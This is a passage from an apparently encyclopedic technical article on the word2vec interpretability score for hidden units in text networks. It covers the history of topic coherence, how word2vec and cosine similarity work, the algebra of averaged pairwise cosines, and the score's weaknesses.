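# Scoring the Interpretability of Neurons by the word2vec Similarity of Their Top-Correlated Words

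## Background: hidden units, word lists and word vectors

The word2vec interpretability score is an automatic measure of whether a person could make sense of a single neuron in a neural network that processes text. To compute it, researchers find the ten or so words that correlate most strongly with the neuron's activity, look up a vector for each word in a published collection, and average the similarity of the vectors over all pairs of words. A neuron whose words are "goal", "match" and "league" should score higher than one whose words are unrelated. Nevin Zhang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology introduced the score for neurons in 2016, combining two older ideas, summarizing a hidden variable with a list of words and representing words as vectors.

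### Hidden units

A very small network that sorts news stories might have a vocabulary of five words: goal, match, league, bank and loan. Each story enters the network as a bag of words, a list of how often each vocabulary word occurs, but not the order of the words. A short football report might be (2, 1, 0, 0, 0). Real vocabularies are much larger. Li, Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Building Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks using Tree Receptive Fields*, dropped very common words such as "the" and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest.

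The hidden units, also called neurons, sit between the input and the output. A hidden unit is an internal variable of the network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In a simple design, the network computes the activation by multiplying each word count by a weight, adding the products and a constant, and applying a fixed function to the sum. Suppose one unit has weights of 0.9 for "goal", 0.7 for "match", 0.5 for "league", −0.8 for "bank" and −0.6 for "loan", with a constant of −0.5. The football report gives 2 × 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 2.0, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x) turns into an activation of 0.88. A story with "bank" twice and "loan" once gives −2.7, and an activation of 0.06.

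Anyone looking at those weights would call this the football unit, but the training procedure doesn't require any unit to track football. It adjusts the weights until the network's final output matches the right answers for the training documents, and those answers don't specify what the hidden units should track. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, accordingly treats hidden units as features that nobody observes directly but that help with prediction. Some networks have no right answers to match and train by reconstructing their own input, which also leaves the role of each hidden unit unspecified. A unit may come to track football, football together with divorce cases, or nothing that has a name.

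A researcher can interpret a unit by reading its weights when the vocabulary has five words, but not when it has 10,000 and the network has several layers. A unit in the second layer has no weights on words, because its inputs are the activations of the first layer. To describe it, a researcher has to check which words tend to appear in the documents where its activation is high.

### Topic models and their word lists

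People who worked with topic models already had this habit. A topic model is a statistical model that finds recurring themes in a collection of documents. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. It works from bags of words, and its topics, like hidden units, have no names, so people usually print each topic's most probable words. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) used the top ten in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* and found that these were usually enough to convey a topic's subject and distinguish it from other topics.

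Some of the word lists that Newman and colleagues got from news articles have an obvious theme, such as "space earth moon science scientist light nasa mission planet mars", while others, such as "king bond berry bill ray rate james treas byrd key", do not. They report that the unclear lists are stable statistical features of the data rather than accidents of fitting the model. Similarly, a unit with a baffling list may be tracking a real pattern that no reader would recognise as a theme.

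Researchers had mostly evaluated topic models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts documents it has not seen. Perplexity turned out to be a poor guide to whether the topics made sense. In a 2009 experiment by Jonathan Chang and others, people sometimes preferred the models with worse perplexity. Asking people to judge every topic is slow, so Newman and colleagues tried to predict their judgments automatically. Topic coherence is the general name for automatic measures of how well a topic's top words belong together.

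Their recipe has two parts. Choose some measure of how related two words are, then apply it to all 45 pairs in a ten-word list and take the mean or the median. They tried measures from WordNet (a database of word senses), from Wikipedia and from Google searches. The most consistent was pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words turn up together with how often they would do so by chance:

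$$PMI(w_i, w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i, w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}$$

Newman and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sliding a ten-word window over all of English Wikipedia, about a billion words. If two words each appear in one window in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one window in a million. If they actually appear together in one window in 50,000, the ratio is 20 and the PMI (with natural logarithms) is about 3.

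PMI is high for words that often appear together, but some closely related words rarely do. A reporter who has written "doctor", for example, has less need of "physician" in the same sentence. In *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics* (2013), Aletras and Stevenson instead compared the contexts in which words appear. For each topic word, they collected the words that occur within five places of it in Wikipedia, weighted each by its PMI with the topic word, and used the resulting numbers as a vector. Two words count as similar if their vectors are similar, even if the words never appear together. This method relies on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts.

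The method can understate how similar two words are. One of the strongest context words for "coast" was "ivory", because of the country Ivory Coast, but "beach" and "sea" don't share that context word. The vector for "coast" mixes two uses of the word, which lowers its similarity to "beach".

In *An Analysis of the Coherence of Descriptors in Topic Modeling* (2015), O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues kept averaging over word pairs but replaced the vectors of neighbour counts with word2vec vectors they trained on Wikipedia. In these vectors, "school" and "education" have a similarity of 0.54, while "school" and the vaguer "year" have a similarity of 0.20.

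### How word2vec makes a vector

word2vec is a method, and a piece of free software, for turning a large body of text into one vector per word. Here a vector is simply a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with that many dimensions. No single number in the list has a meaning that anyone assigned to it. The numbers come out of a guessing game.

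*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to learn word vectors by predicting words. In the continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW), the program averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word. The paper reports the best results with four words on either side. In the skip-gram version, the program starts from one word and predicts its neighbours. In both versions, the user keeps the vectors after training and discards the predictor.

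Predicting one word out of a million is expensive, because the program would have to compare the right answer with every other word in the vocabulary. Later that year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, offered a cheaper task called negative sampling: tell a real pair of neighbours from a made-up one. Each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$, and each word also has a second vector $v'$ for when it serves as a neighbour. For a real pair $(w, c)$ and $k$ randomly drawn words $c_1, \dots, c_k$, training tries to make this quantity large:

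$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{c_i} \cdot v_w)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the football unit, and the dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The first term grows when the vectors of true neighbours have a large dot product, and the sum grows when those of random pairs have a small or negative one. Without the random pairs, the task would have a useless solution in which every word got the same vector.

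A single training step shows why words used alike end up with similar vectors. Differentiating the first term with respect to $v_w$ gives $(1 - \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w))\,v'_c$. Each real pair therefore pushes the word's vector in the direction of its neighbour's second vector, and the push is larger when the current prediction is worse. "School" and "university" both occur near words like "students" and "teacher", so they receive many of the same pushes. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, a 2013 paper on word2vec and translation, uses these two words to explain why training brings related words together.

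That is an intuition, not a proof. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) explained the equations in detail, but on why the method gives good vectors they wrote, "Good question. We don't really know." They called the account in terms of shared contexts "very hand-wavy". The survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) describes a partial answer from further work in 2014, in which Goldberg proved that skip-gram can be viewed as implicitly factorising a matrix of PMI values. This means finding short vectors whose dot products approximate the entries of a large table of word associations. Word2vec is therefore closer to the older coherence measures than it looks, since Newman and colleagues averaged PMI directly, Aletras and Stevenson built vectors from it, and skip-gram compresses it.

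### Cosine similarity

All these researchers compare word vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In two dimensions, let a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction. The dot product of a and (−4, 3) is −12 + 12 = 0, so these vectors are at right angles and their similarity is 0. The vectors a and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (6, 8), which points in the same direction as a but is twice as long, has a similarity of 1 with it.

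The cosine between real vectors for two different words is rarely near 1. On the project page of Google's *word2vec*, the two nearest neighbours of "france" are "spain" at 0.68 and "belgium" at 0.67, and the tenth is "catalonia" at 0.53. A reader who expects similar words to score 0.9 will misread almost every number in this literature. The average over a whole list will usually be lower than these scores, because a few loosely connected words are enough to give most of its 45 pairs small cosines.

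### The Google News vectors

Training word2vec takes a lot of text, so most people who want word vectors download a ready-made set. The set relevant here, released by Google, has a 300-number vector for each of 3 million words and phrases. Google trained it on about 100 billion words from the Google News dataset.

The phrases are there because some expressions have meanings that can't be worked out from their individual words, such as the newspaper name *Boston Globe*. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues therefore searched the text for pairs of words that occur together much more often than their separate frequencies suggest, and replaced each pair with a single token. They repeated the search two to four times to form longer phrases such as "New York Times". A common but uninformative pair like "this is" stayed as two words.

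In the released file, an underscore joins the parts of a phrase, as in "Yangtze_River", and each spelling has a separate entry. For example, when Google's demonstration program looks for the neighbours of "Chinese river", it returns "Yangtze_River", "Yangtze_river", "Yangtze" and "Yangtse", each with its own vector and similarity. Anyone who looks up a neuron's words therefore has to match the file's spelling and underscores. A word with no entry is out of vocabulary and has no vector to compare.

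Google trained the file with CBOW, according to a forum post in which Mikolov gives the command. The post is quoted in Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, the documentation of a repackaged copy. The training used a window of five words, three random words for each real one, and a minimum of ten occurrences for a word to get a vector. The wording of the two 2013 papers suggests skip-gram but doesn't settle the question. The PMI result above is about skip-gram, so it doesn't necessarily apply to these vectors.

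### From topics to neurons

The score for hidden units appeared in September 2016 in *Sparse Boltzmann Machines with Structure Learning as Applied to Text Analysis* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which argues for a new way to build networks. Its models have one layer of hidden units over a layer of word counts. Each hidden unit connects only to a subset of words that are strongly correlated in the data, rather than to every word as in the standard version. Chen, Zhang and colleagues expected such units to be easier to understand and to fit the documents better, and they used the score to support the claim about understanding.

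They took ten words for each unit, looked up their Google News vectors and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. They called the result both the "compactness" of the word list and the "interpretability score" of the unit. The second name is a stronger claim, because it is about what a person would make of the unit, and the score measures only the geometry of ten vectors.

The 2016 paper picked the ten words by the absolute size of their connection weights, so a word that strongly suppresses a unit could enter its list. This ranking would put "goal" first and "bank" second for the football unit from earlier. In 2018 the group switched to correlation. *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion* (2018) describes the procedure: run all the documents through the network, record each unit's activation on each document, and keep the ten words with the highest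 correlation with the unit. This also works for units in upper layers, which have no direct connections to words. Li and colleagues also used correlations and printed some of their lists. One unit has "tylenol diabetic acids kidneys", which are medical words. Another has "xp desktop adobe peut cpu", which are computer words except for the French verb "peut".

Mathematically, this is the measure that O'Callaghan and colleagues had proposed for topics a year earlier, with different vectors. The 2016 paper on neurons cites neither them nor any of the work on topic coherence. In December 2016 the same Hong Kong group applied compactness to topics too, in *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). That paper credited the measure to the group's own September paper and reported it alongside an older coherence score. It called the older score intrinsic,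 because it counts co-occurrences in the documents under study, and compactness extrinsic, because it relies on a large outside corpus. It doesn't cite O'Callaghan and colleagues either. It is hard to tell from reference lists whether the group arrived at the formula independently. The topic-model researchers had checked their coherence measures against human ratings, but the paper on neurons neither cited those checks nor ran its own. Its evidence that the lists made sense was a handful of examples, which the researchers judged "clearly meaningful".

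Even a successful check on topics would not establish that the score works for hidden units. An LDA topic is a distribution over words, so its ten most probable words are part of the topic itself. A hidden unit is a function of the whole document, and its ten most correlated words only summarise its behaviour, possibly badly. A high score therefore means that a person could understand the unit only if the list describes the unit faithfully and the average cosine tracks what people find coherent.

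## How the score is computed, and what its algebra implies

To score a network, a researcher reduces each hidden unit to a list of ten words and then each list to a number, losing information at both steps.

### From documents to a word list

In *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion*, the researchers record each hidden unit's activation on every document, so each unit ends up with a row of numbers, one per document. Every vocabulary word already has a row like this, made up of its counts in the documents. The correlation between the two rows measures how closely the word's count and the unit's activation rise and fall together. The usual formula, due to Pearson, is

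$$r = \frac{\sum_d (a_d - \bar a)(x_d - \bar x)}{\sqrt{\sum_d (a_d - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_d (x_d - \bar x)^2}}$$

where $a_d$ is the unit's activation on document $d$, $x_d$ is the word's count in that document, and the bars mark averages over all documents.

Suppose there are only four documents. A unit has activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 on them, and "goal" occurs 2, 1, 0 and 0 times. The average activation is 0.5 and the average count is 0.75. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.4, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.3 for the unit and 1.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75 for the word. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives the numerator, 1.1. The squares sum to 0.5 for the unit and 2.75 for the word, so the denominator is √(0.5 × 2.75), or about 1.17. The correlation is therefore about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

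The researchers repeat this for every word in the vocabulary and keep the ten words with the highest correlations.

They don't give the formula, though, and Pearson's is only the most likely reading of "correlation". Neither they nor Li and colleagues, who used the same kind of list in 2018, say whether they correlated activations with word counts or with whether each word was present. The choice can change the order of the list. If "match" occurs once in each of the first two documents and never in the others, its correlation with the unit is 0.99. That puts it ahead of "goal" if counts are used, but the two words tie if only presence is used.

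Li and colleagues are also unclear about how they treated negative correlations. A list in descending order leaves out words that go with low activation. They took the words with the "strongest correlations", which could mean the same thing or could include strongly negative ones. Both groups of networks used rectified linear units, whose activation is zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. Such a unit can be zero on every document, which makes the denominator of the correlation zero and the correlation undefined for every word. Neither paper covers this case. Someone repeating the work would have to guess at all of this and could get somewhat different lists from the same network.

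### From a word list to a score

The next step is to look up the Google News vector for each of the ten words and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2017), in *A Novel Document Generation Process for Topic Detection*, write out the average for a list of topic words, and the formula for a hidden unit is the same. For a list of $m$ words,

$$C = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

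The fraction in front is one divided by the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten words. The model score is then the plain average of the unit scores $C_1, \dots, C_F$ over the $F$ hidden units considered:

$$Q = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{f=1}^{F} C_f$$

Both 2018 papers considered only the units in the top hidden layer, so their model scores contain no information about the layers below.

A four-word list is small enough to work by hand. Take "goal", "match", "league" and "bank", with these invented cosines:

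| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| goal, match | 0.62 |
| goal, league | 0.48 |
| match, league | 0.55 |
| goal, bank | 0.10 |
| match, bank | 0.08 |
| league, bank | 0.05 |

The six pairwise similarities add up to 1.88, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.31. No pair has a similarity near 0.31. The three football pairs average 0.55, and the three pairs with "bank" average 0.08. "Bank" lowers the score this much because one word in a four-word list belongs to half of the pairs. In a ten-word list, one word belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, or a fifth.

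Chen, Chen and Zhang remark that the score falls as the list gets longer, and they used only four words per topic because some of their topics had no more than that. The score falls because words near the top of a list tend to be more closely related to one another than words further down, so a shorter list keeps the best pairs. The formula alone doesn't cause the fall, since averaging the scores of every possible four-word selection from a ten-word list gives exactly the ten-word score, because each pair appears in the same number of selections. A four-word score and a ten-word score therefore aren't comparable, even for the same unit.

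### Weights or correlations

In the 2016 paper, Chen and colleagues ranked words by absolute connection weight instead of correlation, which can give the same unit a very different score. For the football unit from the previous section, the top three words by absolute weight are "goal", "bank" and "match", which score 0.27 using the cosines in the table. If the three words with the highest correlations were "goal", "match" and "league", the unit would score 0.55.

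The average cosine is the wrong score for words chosen by absolute weight, because it will be low for the units that separate two subjects most cleanly. A unit that turns on for football and off for banking, for example, arguably separates sport from finance. Absolute weights can be defended because they keep "bank" in that unit's list, which would otherwise show only half of the distinction. But when the words are listed without signs, as in "goal bank match", a reader can't tell which ones turn the unit off.

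Weights also don't reflect how often a word occurs. A word found in three of 10,000 documents can have the largest weight and still barely affect what the unit does across the collection. Ranking words by their direct weights would miss any word that affects a unit only indirectly. Chen and colleagues connected the hidden units of their sparse networks in a tree, partly so that a word with no direct connection to a unit could still influence it through a neighbouring unit.

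Correlation deals with both problems, because it uses only the activations and the words, however many connections or layers lie between them. The drawback is that a correlated word need not have any influence on the unit. "Referee" could have a weight of zero in the football unit and still make the top ten, because stories with "goal" and "match" often mention a referee. A correlation list describes the documents on which a unit is active, which is often what a person wants to know, but it doesn't identify the inputs that affect the unit.

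Even among rules that avoid weights, the choice of rule changes the list. Each hidden variable in Chen, Chen and Zhang's topic model splits a collection into documents on a topic and documents off it, and they ranked words by the difference in average frequency between the two groups. For one variable, learned from papers on artificial intelligence, this gave "neural-network layer deep architecture hinton deep-learning". "Layer" comes second because it makes up 0.47% of the words in papers on the topic and 0.07% elsewhere. The surname "hinton" comes fifth, at 0.19% and 0.01%. But the use of "layer" also varies widely between papers within each group. Chen, Chen and Zhang also published the standard deviations, so the differences can be converted into correlations. Ranked by correlation, "hinton" moves up to first of the six, at about 0.46, and "layer" drops to last, at about 0.24. Unlike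 the raw difference, which favours common words, correlation favours words that mark the topic reliably, even if they are rare.

### The average as the length of a sum

However the words get onto the list, the rest of the calculation has a simple geometric form. Scale every word vector to length 1 and call the results $u_1, \dots, u_m$. The cosine of two words is now just their dot product. Let $s$ be the sum of all the vectors, and multiply out its squared length:

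$$\|s\|^2 = \sum_i u_i \cdot u_i + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j = m + m(m-1)\,C$$

Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, which gives the $m$. The remaining terms are the cosines of all the pairs, each counted twice. Rearranging gives

$$C = \frac{\|s\|^2 - m}{m(m-1)}$$

The score depends only on the number of words and the length of the sum of their unit vectors. For ten words, it is (L² − 10)/90, where L is that length. If all ten vectors point the same way, L is 10 and the score is 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, L² is 10 and the score is 0. If they sum to zero, the score is −10/90, or about −0.11.

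The lowest possible score for a list of m words is −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten words and −0.33 for four, and reaches −1 only for two. The cosine between two words can be as low as −1, but the average over ten words can't come close because ten vectors can't all point in opposite directions from one another.

The identity is a standard tool for grouping documents. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Group average agglomerative clustering* uses it to measure how similar the documents in a cluster are without comparing every pair. The page also explains why the average should leave out each item's similarity with itself, which is always 1 and makes up a larger share of the total in a small group. With self-similarities included, ten unrelated words whose vectors are at right angles would score 0.10 and four would score 0.25, so shorter lists would score higher even when their words were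 no more related. The word2vec score leaves self-similarities out, but a later measure for language models includes them.

Aletras and Stevenson also scored lists by averaging the cosine between each word's vector and the centroid, which is the mean of the list's word vectors. For vectors of length 1, the average of these cosines is $\|s\|/m$, which depends on the same $\|s\|$ as the pairwise score, so the two scores rank lists with the same number of words in the same order. Aletras and Stevenson's vectors were not necessarily of length 1, so the rankings in their experiments may not have matched exactly, but the two scores' correlations with human ratings never differed by more than 0.02.

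Many arrangements of vectors have a sum of the same length, so the average can't distinguish between them. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, shows how this can mislead researchers in a neighbouring field. Subtracting the overall average from $K$ vectors makes them sum to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the identity guarantees an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever their arrangement. Some researchers had subtracted the average in this way, found an average cosine close to −1/(K − 1) among $K$ groups of vectors inside a language model, and taken it as evidence that training had spread the groups out evenly in a perfectly symmetric arrangement. Abrahao retracted evidence of this kind from an earlier version of the paper.

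Very different arrangements of vectors can have the same average cosine. If four arrows on a map point north, east, south and west, two of the six pairwise cosines are −1 and the other four are 0, for an average of −1/3. If the arrows instead point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, all six cosines are −1/3, so the average is the same. Abrahao's remedy is to look at how much the individual cosines vary. The word2vec score is computed without first subtracting an average from the vectors in a top-word list, so it can vary and isn't empty in the way Abrahao's earlier figures were, but it still can't show how the words are arranged.

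### Different lists with the same score

Readers of a word list care mostly about the arrangement. Each list below is invented and has ten words. Except in the last row, related pairs of words have a cosine of 0.60 and unrelated pairs have a cosine of 0.05.

| Invented list | Cosines of its pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine related words and one stray | 36 at 0.60, 9 at 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Seven related words and three strays | 21 at 0.60, 24 at 0.05 | 0.31 |
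| Two groups of five related words | 20 at 0.60, 25 at 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Ten loosely related words | 45 at 0.29 | 0.29 |

The bottom three rows have nearly the same score. A person would probably describe seven football words and three unrelated ones as "football, with some noise". Five football words and five divorce words would suggest a unit with two clear meanings. Ten loosely related words, say from general business news, might not suggest anything in particular. A researcher therefore can't tell from a score of about 0.3 whether a unit has two clear meanings or one vague one.

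Lists like these do occur, at least in topic models. For *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (Mimno, Wallach and colleagues, 2011), two experts from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke judged 148 topics that a model had found in abstracts of medical research. They rated 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. Of the 58 that fell short, they labelled 21 "intruded", which covers both unrelated groups of words joined arbitrarily and good lists with a few stray words, and 23 "chained", meaning that a shared word links two separate ideas. In "acids fatty nucleic", for example, "acids" goes with both of the other words, but fatty acids and nucleic acids are different subjects. A topic could have more than one fault, but only three seemed random. If neurons are anything like topics, a poor list is far more likely to be a mixture of sensible pieces than a random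 set of words, and the average is hardest to interpret for such mixtures.

A chained list can also score too high. If "acids" has a cosine of 0.50 with both "fatty" and "nucleic", and those two have a cosine of 0.05 with each other, the average is 0.35. This is higher than the average for the two groups of five in the table, although this list also mixes two subjects.

Chen and colleagues published only the averages, but they could easily have reported other statistics that distinguish the two lists. The standard deviation of the cosines is about 0.27 in the list with two groups and zero in the loosely related list. The median would also separate them, since 25 of the 45 pairs in the two-group list have a cosine of 0.05.

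They also skipped words that have no vector. Suppose the stray in the first row of the table has none. The 36 remaining pairs are all at 0.60, so the unit's score rises from 0.49 to 0.60, although its list hasn't changed. If one of the nine related words lacks a vector instead, the score falls only from 0.49 to 0.48. These effects balance if every word is equally likely to lack a vector. One chance in ten of a score of 0.60 and nine in ten of about 0.48 average out to 0.49, for the same reason that the four-word selections earlier averaged out to the ten-word score. Skipping therefore inflates scores on average only if strays are more likely than other words to lack vectors. That seems plausible for misspellings and fragments of foreign languages, but less so for ordinary words that don't fit the list.

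### What the list leaves out

The score does not check whether the top ten words describe the unit well. Every unit has a top ten, even one that barely correlates with any word, and the correlations only determine which words make the list. Ten words with correlations around 0.6 therefore give the same score as the same ten words with correlations around 0.06.

Low correlations are quite likely, because most words are rare. For a word that is either present or absent, the correlation with a unit works out as

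$$r = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{\sigma_a}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of documents containing the word, $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the unit's average activations with and without it, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the activation. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of documents, and its presence raises the activation by a full standard deviation on average. That's a large effect, but the correlation is only 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in activation that goes along with the word, which here is 1%. Ten such words can't account for more than about a tenth of the variation unless they combine in unusual ways, and words on the same subject often occur in the same documents, so they would usually account for less. A researcher could report this share next to the score, but neither of the 2018 papers gives any correlations for its lists.

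Weighting each pair of words by how strongly they correlate with the unit may not improve the score. Mimno and colleagues' coherence measure for topics adds up a co-occurrence term for each pair of top words. They tested weighting the terms by the words' probabilities in the topic or by their positions in the list, but equal weights predicted experts' judgments better. However, they were testing how coherent a list is, not how well it represents a hidden unit. Weighting also can't fix a list whose words all correlate weakly with the unit.

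A cut-off at ten words can also hide a whole meaning. A unit might be active on both football stories and divorce cases. If the two sets of words have similar correlations, each might get five places on the list, and the score will be about 0.29. If the football words have slightly higher correlations, they could fill all ten places, with the divorce words in places eleven to twenty, and the score is then 0.60. A small change in correlations near the cut-off can therefore turn a poor score into an excellent one, although the unit has two meanings in both cases.

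### Averaging over units

Chen and colleagues write of the model score, "Obviously the score depends heavily on the number of hidden units," but they don't explain why. This isn't quite obvious from the formula, which divides by the number of units, so adding an exact copy of every unit to a network wouldn't change its model score.

The number of units matters because new units usually differ from the old ones. Suppose a network has 100 units with an average score of 0.20, and a larger network has those same 100 units plus another 100 that average 0.08. The larger network scores 0.14, so it looks less interpretable, although a person could understand just as many units in it as in the smaller one. Deleting the 100 lower-scoring units would raise the score back to 0.20 without making any unit clearer.

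Mimno and colleagues saw a similar effect in topic models. As they increased the number of topics, the smallest topics were almost always of poor quality. In a neural network, adding units could instead raise the score, because each unit in a small network may have to cover several subjects, and extra units could let each one specialize. The algebra doesn't determine whether larger networks score higher or lower, so a difference in score between networks of different sizes could come from the size alone.

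Comparing networks with the same number of units removes one unfair advantage but may introduce another, because a size that suits one kind of network can be bad for the other. Chen and colleagues gave the fully connected networks the sizes their own method had settled on, which were 112 hidden units for machine-learning papers, 194 for articles from the reference-sharing site CiteULike, and 326 for *New York Times* stories. The fully connected networks had predicted unseen documents best with 110, 60 and 120 units, respectively. On the second and third collections, they therefore had about three times as many units as suited them. Chen and colleagues had shown that such networks overfit when they get too large, but didn't publish interpretability scores for the fully connected networks at their best sizes.

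Li and colleagues gave their networks approximately the same number of top-layer units, for fairness, while *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion* doesn't mention any matching. Even with equal numbers of units, different networks can have the same average. A model score of 0.15 could mean that every unit scores 0.15, or that half score 0.30 and half score 0. The second network would be more useful to someone looking for units to interpret. A network of 300 units that all track football would score higher than both, since the average doesn't depend on whether the units cover different subjects.

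## What the similarity of two word2vec vectors reflects

The algebra takes as given a list's 45 cosines, which come from the Google News vectors. Anything that raises or lowers those cosines therefore changes the unit's score, even if it doesn't affect how easily a person could name the unit.

### Similar words and related words

Psychologists distinguish association, or relatedness, which links coffee and cups, from similarity, which links cups and mugs. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a test of 999 word pairs, to measure how well word vectors capture similarity in particular. They took 900 pairs from a database of free associations, in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind, and made the other 99 by pairing words at random. They asked 500 native English speakers to rate the pairs, warning them that related things are not necessarily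 similar. An older test, WordSim-353, had mixed the two relations, and its raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, more than "car" and "train".

Such a test scores a set of vectors by the rank correlation between its cosines and people's ratings, which is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order. The models that Hill and colleagues tried scored between 0.10 and 0.41, with word2vec the best, while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.67. For the Google News vectors, *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) reports 0.44 on SimLex-999, 0.68 on WordSim-353 and 0.78 on MEN, another test of relatedness. The cosines follow relatedness better than similarity, and noisy ratings don't explain the gap, since people agreed with one another slightly less on WordSim-353 than on SimLex-999.

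Word2vec scores reflect how related two words are as well as how similar they are, which mostly helps when scoring neurons. A football unit might list "goal", "referee" and "stadium", which are related but not similar, so a strict measure of similarity would give it a lower score. But word2vec favours similarity more than some older methods do. When Hill and colleagues trained several models on the same news corpus, word2vec did best on the similarity benchmark SimLex-999, while latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of co-occurrence counts, did best on the relatedness benchmark MEN. A list of similar things, such as "surgeon physician dentist nurse", will therefore probably outscore a thematic list such as "surgeon hospital scalpel anaesthetic", although a person could easily name what the words in either list have in common.

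The raters gave the opposites "smart" and "dumb" only 0.60 out of 10 for similarity, and "shrink" and "grow" 0.23. But opposites fit the same sentences. Prices rise or fall, and reviewers call a film good or bad, so the two vectors receive many of the same updates in training and end up close together. All the neural models that Hill and colleagues tested, including word2vec, did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, which include "shrink" and "grow".

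A unit with the top words "excellent terrible superb awful" may therefore score about as well as one with "excellent superb wonderful brilliant". The first responds to strong opinions of any kind and the second to praise, which is a large difference in a network that sorts reviews. Ranking words by absolute weight, as the 2016 paper did, makes this worse. A unit that separates football from banking then loses points because "bank" is in its list, but a unit that separates praise from complaint loses almost none, because the words that lower its activation have vectors close to those of the words that raise it.

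Different forms of one word also fit nearly the same sentences. For example, Google's program lists four spellings of the Yangtze's name near "Chinese river", all with cosines between 0.59 and 0.67. A unit whose top words are "play plays played playing" would probably score higher than one whose top words are "actor stage script audience". People could name what either unit detects, so the high score isn't exactly wrong, but a detector for one verb is a much smaller discovery than a detector for theatre. Reducing every word to its stem before training the network would remove the advantage.

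Units that track grammar have the opposite problem. Suppose a unit responds to past-tense verbs and its top words are "walked sold decided melted". Anyone who spots the pattern can name it, but the verbs have little in common except their tense, so most of the cosines will probably be low. The Google News vectors are also weaker on verbs, with a correlation of 0.36 on SimVerb-3500, a verb similarity test. This matters less for bag-of-words networks, which receive little grammatical information, than for networks that process words in order.

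### One vector for each spelling

Word2vec gives "bank" a single vector that covers both its financial sense and its river sense. As a simplification, suppose each sense had its own vector of length 1, the two were at right angles, and the word's vector were their average, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If 90% of the uses are financial, the word's vector is (0.9, 0.1). It mostly represents the financial sense, with a cosine of 0.99 to that sense and 0.11 to the river sense.

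A person reading "river bank flood shore" can tell from the other words which sense of "bank" is meant. Hill and colleagues relied on this ability when they showed raters pairs of words without any sentence around them. The average cosine doesn't adjust for context in this way, so a word used in a rare sense lowers the score much as an unrelated word would. Using the earlier figures for seven related words and three strays, a clear list with three words used in rare senses could score 0.31 instead of 0.60.

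Which sense of a word is rare depends on the news, where "cell" probably appears mostly in stories about phones and prisons. That would lower the score of a unit that has learned cell biology. Scores are likely to drop most for technical vocabularies that borrow everyday words ("kernel", "tree", "network"). The Google News file has separate vectors for "Apple" and "apple", but that helps only if the researcher hasn't converted the documents to lower case.

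Blending can also push a score up. If the two senses of "bank" were equally common, its vector would have a cosine of 0.71 with the vector of each sense. If a unit's list mixed finance words and river words, "bank" would look related to both groups and raise the average, as "acids" did in the chained topic "acids fatty nucleic".

### Why unrelated words do not average zero

Unrelated words can have a word2vec similarity above zero, so a positive score doesn't necessarily indicate a theme. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), random words have an average cosine of zero if their vectors point evenly in all directions. Word2vec vectors don't meet this condition. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained small skip-gram models on Wikipedia, with 50 numbers for each of about 70,000 words. They compared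 400 words, from very common to rare, with the average vector. All the dot products were positive, because the vectors sit together in a narrow cone.

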